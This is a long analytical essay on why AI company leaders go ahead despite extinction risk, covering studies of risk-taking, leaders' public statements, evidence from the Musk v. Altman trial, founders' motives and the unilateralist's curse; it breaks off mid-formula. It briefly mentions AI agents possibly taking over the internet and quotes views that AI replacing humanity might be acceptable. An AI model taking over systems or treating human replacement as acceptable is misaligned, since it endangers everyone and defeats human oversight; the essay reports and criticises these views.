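Three hypothetical AI leaders all go ahead with a project that a well-informed outsider thinks has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Anna goes ahead because of her risk tolerance. She agrees with the outsider about the risk and wants what most people want, but gambles with known odds trouble her so little that she would accept a risk of up to 35%. Ben goes ahead because of his beliefs. He is as cautious as most people and would accept a risk of up to 5%, but he is sure that his team can control the technology and puts the risk at 2%. Clara goes ahead because of her values. She agrees that the risk is 20% and dislikes gambling, but she believes that AI would cure her child's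 fatal illness, so she would accept a risk of up to 33%.

Weber and colleagues tried to separate these causes by asking 121 of their students how risky each activity seemed and how much they would gain from it. They deliberately included some of the most daring students. Even so, about nine in ten were less willing to do an activity the riskier it seemed, and hardly any were attracted by the danger itself. Most of those who said they would do risky things thought the risk was small or the benefit large.

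This favours beliefs and values over risk tolerance as the explanation, but the direction of cause is uncertain. Students who saw large benefits in an activity also tended to see little risk in it, even though larger rewards usually come with larger risks. Some may have decided that an activity was safe because they already wanted to do it. Ben may have arrived at his 2% in the same way.

Founders tend to be optimistic about their own companies. Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 new business owners in 1988, and 81% of them put their chances of success at seven in ten or better. A third said that success was certain. They were less hopeful about other businesses like theirs. Morantz notes in *Entrepreneurs and Risk* that, at best, half of new businesses survive five years. Founders can be realistic about other businesses and still expect their own to be the exception,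 which helps explain why people starting businesses in the American survey were pessimistic about new firms in general. But Cooper and his colleagues questioned people who had already started, and some of them may have become confident only after committing.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo avoided that problem in a 1999 experiment. Participants decided whether to enter a market in which only the highest-ranked entrants would make money. In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on skill at a quiz or puzzle. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill, and as a group they earned less. They entered because they expected to be better than the others. Their tolerance for risk can't explain the difference, because the same people played both versions.

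*Making Sense of the Death Race*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, extends the case for mistaken belief from losing money to losing one's life, with examples of inventors and scientists who may have harmed or killed themselves by mistake:

- Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded.
- Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from a product that he insisted was safe.
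- Isaac Newton became ill and partly lost his mind from mercury poisoning after decades of experiments in alchemy.
- The statistician Ronald Fisher disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, smoked himself, and died of colon cancer.

These cases show that an interest in staying alive does not guarantee good judgement about danger, even in very intelligent people. They provide little evidence of how common such mistakes are, because the list leaves out inventors who saw a danger and stopped. Some of the examples are also weak. Yudkowsky and Soares say that long-term smokers get colon cancer 39% more often than non-smokers. If so, smoking causes only about 28% of the colon cancers among long-term smokers, so Fisher's death probably had another cause. Valier may have understood that rocket engines can explode, which would make him an example of risk tolerance rather than mistaken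 belief.

Founders' values can lead them to the same behaviour even when they judge the odds correctly. Many founders know that they will probably fail but "won't be happy doing anything else", as the strategy scholar Travis Howell told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association. Such people put a low value on not building (S), which raises the maximum risk they will accept.

A few people in AI also have an unusually high D, the value they place on the outcome in which everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems through rewards, asking whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and took humanity's place. If D is 50 instead of 0, the threshold for someone whose life would be 5% better after winning rises from 4.8% to 9.1%, so that person could accept a larger risk without enjoying risk or underestimating it.

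### What would change each leader's mind

Weber and colleagues point out that the cause of risk-taking matters a great deal to someone who wants to change it, but not to someone who only wants to predict it. Suppose new experiments convince Anna, Ben and Clara that the risk of catastrophe is 30%. Ben stops because his threshold is 5%. Anna and Clara carry on because their thresholds are 35% and 33%.

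Ben had as much reason as anyone to fear death, but the survival stake could not deter him because he didn't believe in the danger. Reminding him that he would die along with everyone else would have achieved nothing, but he changed his decision when he saw evidence about the risk. Anna and Clara had already considered that they might die and decided that the gamble was worth it. To stop them, someone would have to make winning less attractive, offer Clara another way to save her child, or take away their power to decide.

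If most AI leaders resemble Ben, research that measures the danger convincingly could do more to restrain them than choosing leaders with less taste for risk. But people often learn about danger from accidents. After Valier's death, his apprentice developed better safety precautions. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to do the same, so the evidence would have to come beforehand, from experiments or smaller failures. A confident leader can dismiss those as problems the team will solve in time.

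Even good evidence of a risk may not lead people to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite anaesthesia, where between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died, and the rate improved little for more than two decades from the 1950s. Researchers had studied the problem extensively, and the scholars David Hyman and Charles Silver argue that anaesthetists had grown used to the death rate, which looked good by the standards of medicine at the time. The rate fell about a hundredfold after the profession adopted a simple set of monitoring standards in the 1980s. The anaesthetists were not risking their own lives, so AI leaders have a stronger personal reason to act on what they learn. But a leader who has grown used to hearing that AI might kill everyone could accept a high estimate of the risk and still not treat it as a reason to stop.

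## What have AI leaders said and done about high-stakes bets?

Nobody has published a test of how the heads of frontier AI companies respond to a gamble. The available evidence is what they have said in interviews, essays and product launches and what they have spent, which is a poor substitute for a test. Dutch entrepreneurs' ratings of their own boldness barely predicted their choices with real money, and AI leaders speaking in public are also addressing investors, recruits and regulators. Journalists then quote the lines that sound most alarming.

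### Bets of money

In September 2025, soon after Meta committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and other spending through 2028, Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Fortune (2025) reported that he feared superintelligence might arrive in three years when Meta had planned for five, leaving the company out of position. He added that the danger for a company like Meta was probably in "not being aggressive enough", according to Sherwood News.

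Zuckerberg was comparing two possible losses, though out of context his remark sounds like a gambler's. A cautious person who thought being late would be worse than overspending would also spend. The money at risk is Meta's, and nobody would die if the company lost all of it.

Zuckerberg has mostly denied that AI is a gamble with human survival. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication about the AI industry, compiled what technology executives had said about extinction by late 2024. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical". In April 2024 he said that nothing Meta or others would be working on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. The second statement covers only one year, but both suggest that he thinks the danger is low. In this respect he resembles Ben, the hypothetical leader who goes ahead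 because he thinks the technology is safe.

### Bets on survival

At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, Elon Musk said that AI was "most likely going to be great" but that there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance it "goes bad". At the time, his company xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*. "Goes bad" is vague, but Musk also called AI a significant existential threat at the same event.

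Musk made his most quoted remark in July 2025, at the launch of xAI's chatbot Grok 4. He said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would not be good for humanity, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk had just predicted that AI would most likely be good, and that he called the speed of progress "a little terrifying". A day earlier, xAI had been deleting posts in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

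The remark is weaker evidence of recklessness than it looks, because Musk was choosing between seeing AI arrive and missing it, not between building it and leaving it alone. Someone with no taste for risk could say the same about an event they thought they couldn't prevent. Taken literally, the remark means that curiosity makes a bad outcome slightly less bad for him, which would raise D. But raising D from 0 to 10 would lift a threshold of 4.8% only to 5.3%.

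A much higher D would look more like the view that several sources attribute to Google co-founder Larry Page. According to The Obsolete Newsletter's sources, Page has privately dismissed efforts to prevent AI from causing extinction as "sentimental nonsense" and considers superintelligent AI the next step in evolution. This is hearsay, and Page does not run a frontier AI company today.

Sam Altman's statements have changed direction more than once. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June he said in public that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The blog post, which expresses fear, is better evidence of his attitude than the June remark. People often quote that remark as proof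 that he was cavalier, but it has the form of a joke, and a frightened person could make it as easily as an indifferent one.

In November 2023, six months after signing the open letter on extinction, Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct and expected "the best world ever". These positions are compatible, since even a 5% chance of extinction would justify the letter and still leave survival far more likely. An essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. In September 2026 he sounded worried again. Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, reported that he and Dario Amodei had urged world leaders to cooperate because AI could outpace humanity's ability to control it. Altman also wrote that development should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings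 about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

Amodei has been more consistent. In January 2026 he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In the same essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he criticised "doomerism", meaning treating disaster as inevitable or in a quasi-religious way, and said he believed deeply that humanity can prevail. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called building AI too fast "reckless" and feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice, wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, and said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

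Amodei estimates a 10 to 25% risk but also believes people can make the risks "very small". These views are consistent if the estimate is a forecast of what the world will probably do and the belief is about what careful developers could achieve. Quoting only the 25% would then make him look more willing to gamble than he believes he is, while quoting only "very small" would make him look complacent.

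There is much less evidence about Demis Hassabis. He signed the letter on extinction, and The Obsolete Newsletter includes Google DeepMind executives among those who have said that AI could cause extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists the probabilities that eleven well-known people have given for an AI disaster. The list includes Amodei and Musk but not Hassabis, Altman or Zuckerberg. An account of AI leaders based on their most quotable lines would therefore mostly describe Musk and Altman.

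### Do they mean it?

Some critics think the warnings are marketing, because a product that could kill everyone must be powerful enough to buy, and governments might decide to trust only a few large companies to make it. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the fears are older than the companies. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

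Other executives' behaviour also counts against the marketing theory. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, said he had never worried about the technology. If talk of extinction were good for business, more of them would probably have joined in.

Altman's case is less clear. The Obsolete Newsletter notes that he played down the risk of extinction as OpenAI came closer to making a profit, and suggests that investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation may have influenced what AI leaders said. It adds that their views may also have changed as they watched the technology develop. A commenter on the article suspected that Altman had exaggerated the danger to win support for OpenAI and dropped the subject once it was no longer useful.

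Leaders may also be more afraid than they admit. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press but express fear in private (his post is reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was in a position to know, but he was also leaving in protest.

Even a sincere warning shows only how likely a leader thinks disaster is, not how much risk the leader would accept.

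### A coin toss for the Earth

The clearest defence of gambling with the whole world came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and invested early in Anthropic but never ran an AI company. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried described himself as a follower of Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who judged actions by the total happiness they produce. Cowen asked whether a follower of Bentham should be *risk-neutral* about social welfare, caring only about the average outcome. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

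Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said that the new Earth would have to be in a separate universe, because otherwise humanity might have settled it eventually anyway, and that in reality nobody could be sure of the odds. He then agreed to consider the pure hypothetical. He never gave a plain yes, but when Cowen said that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he answered that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence".

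The table shows what happens to someone who keeps playing.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the chance that anything is left is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. Yet the average number of Earths has risen by 22%, because winning all ten rounds leaves 1,024 of them. A risk-neutral player considers only this average, shown in the last column, which rises by 2% with every round.

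The threshold formula gives the same answer. If one Earth is worth 100, two are worth 200 and none is worth 0, the highest acceptable risk is 100/200, or 50%, and the game's 49% risk is just below that. Winning doubles all the stakes but leaves their proportions unchanged, so the threshold is 50% again in the next round, and a player who follows this reasoning never reaches a point at which to stop.

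Cowen's objection refers to the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a coin game that hardly anyone would pay much to play, even though its average winnings are infinite. In his version, each extra round looks like an improvement, but a player who never stops is certain to destroy everything. A risk-neutral player can reply that any fixed number of rounds is still worth playing. Most people would find that hard to accept, because playing for ten rounds means preferring a 1 in 840 chance of 1,024 Earths to keeping the one we have.

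Bankman-Fried's own caveats are strong objections too. If a second Earth added only half as much value as the first, the highest acceptable chance of losing would fall to 33%, and he should refuse to play. If the true chance of winning were 49% instead of 51%, each round would lower the expected value by 2%. A risk-neutral player accepts bets only slightly better than break-even, so a small error in the odds can turn a good bet into a bad one. Another objection is that the people on the first Earth have not agreed to play.

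The survival stake does little to restrain someone who really reasons this way. Bankman-Fried would count his own life as one among eight billion. He would give great weight to everyone dying, but a large enough prize could still outweigh it.

### Boldness as a culture

FTX collapsed in 2022, after Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to cover losses at his trading firm, Alameda Research. At his sentencing in March 2024, the judge described him as a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth. Cowen quoted the remark in his Marginal Revolution post *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. The judge had taken an answer to a philosophical puzzle as a description of the man's character, but Bankman-Fried's use of customers' deposits was much better evidence for that description.

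The statistician and former professional poker player Nate Silver interviewed Bankman-Fried several times for his book *On the Edge*. Confino (2024) reports in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* that Bankman-Fried told Silver that people unwilling to risk ruining their lives were wimps. He also said that anyone who never misses a flight is getting to the airport too early. But Silver considered him "terrible at risk assessment" and thought he could not recognise that Bitcoin might fall. So Bankman-Fried, who sounds like a pure case of risk tolerance, was also badly overconfident. People retell his remarks because FTX failed, and if it had prospered, they might have passed for a successful founder's eccentricities.

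Silver places him at the extreme of a community he calls the River, whose members think in odds and treat most decisions as bets. They tend to be analytical, very competitive and contrarian. The community includes hedge fund managers, venture capitalists, start-up founders and professional gamblers, and Silver counts Musk and himself as members.

Silver gives a less dramatic account of Altman in *On the Edge*. He reports that Altman thinks AI's benefits are too great not to gamble on its risks, and that Altman told him some pessimists just want to look cool. Almost everyone takes risks when the benefits seem large enough, including the students in Weber and colleagues' study, so Altman's view would show an unusual taste for danger only if he also thought the danger was high.

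Silver also warns that people in this community like to say outlandish things to get a reaction. He put Altman "very much in that troll camp" and cited his reported search for $7 trillion to make AI chips, another bet of money. When people are admired for bold talk, it is a poor guide to what they would do. Silver was writing a book about risk-takers, so his interviews portray a culture but can't show how common its attitudes are among AI leaders.

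### Do leaders see less danger than researchers, or accept more?

If AI leaders go ahead because they underestimate the danger, their estimates should be lower than those of other people who know the technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, provides the largest comparison group, with an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Assuming that machines eventually outperform people at every task, the researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

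On that question, 38% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%. The wording made some difference, since between 41% and 51% gave at least 10% on three other questions that asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Seniority had little effect on the answers. Alexander reports that in the next round of the survey, with 1,580 researchers in 2024, more than half gave at least 10%.

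The table compares these answers with the figures from the leaders and two other groups. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people.

| Who | Outcome | Probability | Source |
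|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI "goes bad" | 10–20% | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Amodei | Civilisation-scale catastrophe | 10–25% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% (median) | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) | Grace and colleagues |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) | Grace and colleagues |
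| AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |

The outcomes differ too much for an exact comparison. "Goes bad" could include disasters that most people would survive, which would make Musk's figure less alarming than it looks. His estimate also varies, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives his range as 10 to 30%. The researchers are not authorities on the true risk either. Grace and colleagues point out that they are experts in AI, not forecasting, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

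Still, Musk's and Amodei's public estimates of the danger are above the 2023 median for researchers, though many researchers gave similar ones. Zuckerberg seems to see less danger than the typical researcher. Altman and Hassabis can't be compared without figures of their own. Ignorance or denial could therefore explain why some leaders go ahead, but not all of them, unless they act on different estimates from the ones they give in public.

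Musk and Amodei may accept more risk. If a leader's present life is worth 100 and death is worth 0, accepting a 10% risk of death makes sense only if winning is worth at least 111. The minimum rises to 125 for a 20% risk and 133 for a 25% risk. To accept such risks, a person who is already rich would need either an unusual tolerance for risk or a prize that money can't buy.

But many people who aren't leaders also continue to work on AI despite giving similar odds. A top Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports.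 In the 2023 survey, only 35% of researchers preferred slower progress, while 39% preferred faster progress and 27% were content with the current speed. Opinion may have shifted since then, as more than half of AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026).

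So people below the top are also willing to carry on at a stated risk of 10%. Selection could still explain this, because everyone in these groups chose to work on AI, and people put off by the danger may have chosen something else. A researcher also has much less influence over the outcome than a chief executive, so has less reason to treat the total risk as a personal gamble.

The leaders' figures are similarly ambiguous. They are estimates of the danger from AI as a whole, whoever builds it, whereas the acceptable risk threshold applies to how much a leader's own decision changes that danger. Suppose a leader puts the risk at 20% if their company continues and 22% if it closes and less careful rivals carry on without it. By those estimates, continuing improves the leader's own chance of survival, so even a very cautious person who believed them would continue.

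## Why did people who feared AI catastrophe found AI companies?

The wish to stay alive can be a reason to start an AI company for someone who thinks advanced AI will arrive whatever they do and who expects to be more careful than their rivals. Most of the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence have given some version of this argument. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, which went to trial in spring 2026, made public many of the emails and private notes that some of these founders wrote at the time.

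### DeepMind's safety condition

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when many people thought general AI was science fiction, as Hassabis later recalled in a message to staff published by Google DeepMind. Hassabis had reasons besides fear. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* describes Hassabis as wanting to surpass Newton and Einstein in understanding reality, and as identifying with Ender Wiggin, the hero of a science-fiction novel, who plays a pivotal part in an encounter between two kinds of intelligence.

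Legg was more worried about AI. According to another *Book Review* of the biography, he was Hassabis's link to a circle of thinkers that included Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2011 he called AI his number-one risk for the century. The founders tried to contain the danger by contract, making safety a formal condition of DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to speed up progress. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, because competition made it hard to slow down alone. The digest summarizes a biographer's account, so the wording may not be Hassabis's. If the summary is accurate, he thinks the original plan has not worked.

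### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

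In his next emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman gave some careful thought to incentives. Researchers would get shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so their financial gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build" and nobody would grow richer by rushing out a dangerous system. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

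Musk traced his involvement to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page. He testified in April 2026 that in 2015 Page had predicted an AI utopia and called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, for worrying about the risks. He told the court that this insult was "the reason OpenAI exists", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Musk told this story a decade later, while suing a competitor, but his private emails from the time leave little doubt that he feared Google. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

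Musk feared that AI would kill everyone, which was a reason to go slowly. But he also feared that the wrong person would control it. That gave him a reason to hurry, because building a safe system would not prevent a rival's dictatorship if the rival finished first. In the same email, Musk told his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, or DeepMind would beat them. The competition for staff had already begun on the day OpenAI launched, when Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

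The founders also promised to spread AI widely, so that no single company or person would hold all the power. Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that this approach might "increase the risk to the world". The correspondent argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help unscrupulous people with enough computing power to build the unsafe kind. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, largely agreed, replying that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The founders were telling the public that openness was part of the safety plan while privately expecting to become less open.

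### The fear of one man's control

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computers. Musk had urged them to announce $1 billion in funding at the launch and had promised to cover any shortfall, but he gave about $38 million in the end. When he and the others discussed creating a for-profit company, he demanded a majority of the shares, complete control and the post of chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024). But Musk wrote in an email that he would "unequivocally have initial control", that this would change quickly, and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the votes on a 16-member board.

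On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that he was afraid Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and wrote that it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself if he chose to. They told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and discussions were over.

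Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and in 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that may seek profit while pursuing a stated social purpose (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, 2026). At the trial Altman gave the same reason for resisting Musk that the two men had once given for resisting Google. OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", he said (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

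In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Altman's honesty, considers Altman's account of the split more accurate than Musk's. The emails support Altman on the narrow question of control. They reflect less well on the original theory, because OpenAI was founded to keep AI out of one man's hands, and within two years its founders were fighting over which of them might end up controlling it.

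### What the diary shows about money

The best-known evidence from the trial is Brockman's private journal. In 2017, while weighing Musk's terms, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting the terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Musk vs. Altman*. In the same note, he asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*. So Brockman was thinking about both money and who should control AI.

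That November Brockman wrote that he could not say he was committed to the non-profit, because if they set up a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as proof of deception. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Brockman was explaining why he and Sutskever should refuse Musk's demand for a commitment. It also published more of the entry, in which Brockman writes that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Both sides chose their extracts to win a lawsuit, but in the longer one Brockman seems more worried about breaking a promise than intent on breaking it.

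The "Honest Thoughts" email has attracted less attention than the diary but is more revealing. The diary shows only that Brockman wanted to be rich, which is compatible with careful work. In the email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had not objected earlier to Musk's control, which they themselves considered a danger to the world, because they thought their shares were good enough. They then objected anyway, at the risk of losing their main donor, and offered to give up their shares to keep working with him.

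None of this proves that money was the main motive for OpenAI's change of structure. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) points out that the cost of computing limited the founders' options whatever they wanted. In August 2018 Altman wrote that he would probably take no shares and was not doing it for the money. That December Musk told the founders to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". But Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time he testified, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

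On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had filed his claims too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the case, so neither she nor the jury decided whether the founders had betrayed their mission. Musk said he would appeal.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI after its founding and worked on safety there. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that OpenAI try to prevent a "catastrophic" arms race by building a coalition of AI labs. Hedley told the New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that Brockman did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how they could raise more money and win. Alexander traces years of conflict between Amodei's safety faction and Brockman's business faction to disputes like this one.

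Brockman also made the survival argument. In January 2018 he emailed Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same message he proposed a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, and expected to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. The fear of death was real enough to appear in the company's private plans, but Brockman was so confident about safety that it gave him no reason to slow down.

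Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. His fullest account of why is in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes there that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can inspect its workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a careful developer can lower the risk by taking part.

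That covers only the careful developer's own models. Amodei argues that Anthropic could also make other companies' models safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose Anthropic for that reason, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect, and rivals can copy any safety technique that Anthropic publishes.

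The mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But it works best for practices that candidates can see and that require little sacrifice from a rival. A company might publish a safety report to attract staff and still refuse to delay a profitable model by six months. The evidence also comes from the man whose strategy it supports, and nobody can observe what the other companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

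The main difficulty, as Amodei concedes, is that leading gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He says the company has made many mistakes in balancing the two, but that its record still vindicates the strategy. By November 2026 he was asking for laws to limit the pace of AI development, which suggests that he no longer expects Anthropic's example alone to be enough.

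### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In February 2023 Altman texted Musk that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". The following month he started xAI. In July he argued that the safest AI would be as curious as possible about the truth, because it would find a universe with humanity in it more interesting than one without. This argument is weak, because an AI could find humans interesting and still harm them, as scientists do with laboratory mice.

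OpenAI maintains that Musk sued it to help xAI, which he runs as an ordinary for-profit company. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of evidence, and that this damaged his claim to be defending humanity from a careless developer. A poor record suggests that a founder who has expressed fear of AI for a decade won't necessarily run a careful company, though it doesn't prove that Musk's fears were insincere.

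Sutskever went furthest in trying to remove commercial pressure. In 2017 he suggested to Musk that a new company's mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", where "ex risk" means the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 investors valued it at about $32 billion, though it had nothing to sell. Their backing gives the company time, but investors who pay such a price expect it to build a superintelligence eventually.

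The founders who came after DeepMind each distrusted an existing developer. Altman and Musk distrusted Google, and Amodei, Musk and Sutskever started their later companies after falling out with colleagues at OpenAI.

### Conviction, ambition or rationalisation?

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a simpler explanation. "It's power," he said in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, rejecting the idea that love of humanity drives the contest over AI. The 2017 quarrel partly supports him, because the founders argued far more about who would be in charge than about how to make AI safe.

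Alexander points out that the warnings came before the companies, which is the best reply to the most cynical version of this view, that the founders invented the danger to sell a product. But the order of events can't show why they responded to the danger by founding companies. A person can sincerely fear AI, also want to be important, and see founding a company as a way to act on both. That person has a strong motive to accept the argument for building AI without examining it very hard.

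Many people with the same fears did not found AI companies. Amodei and Paul Christiano wrote a paper on AI safety together in 2016 and both worked on OpenAI's small safety team in 2017. Christiano also left in 2021, but he started a non-profit to research AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He later put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at 50%, well above Amodei's estimate for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. This difference is what one would expect if the people most hopeful about building AI safely are the ones who start companies to do it, but two people are too few to establish a pattern, and these two may have differed in many other ways.

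### The unilateralist's curse

This kind of selection can happen even when everyone is honest, unselfish and averse to risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes cases where any one of several groups can start a project that affects everybody. Each group estimates the project's net benefit, and some estimates are too high. If the project is harmful, one large overestimate can be enough to start it, even if every other group correctly decides against it. This is the *unilateralist's curse*, named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

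Suppose that N groups could each start the project and that its true value to the world is V. Each group's estimate is V plus a random error, and a group goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. When V is negative, the probability that any one group goes ahead by mistake is

p = 1 − F(−V),

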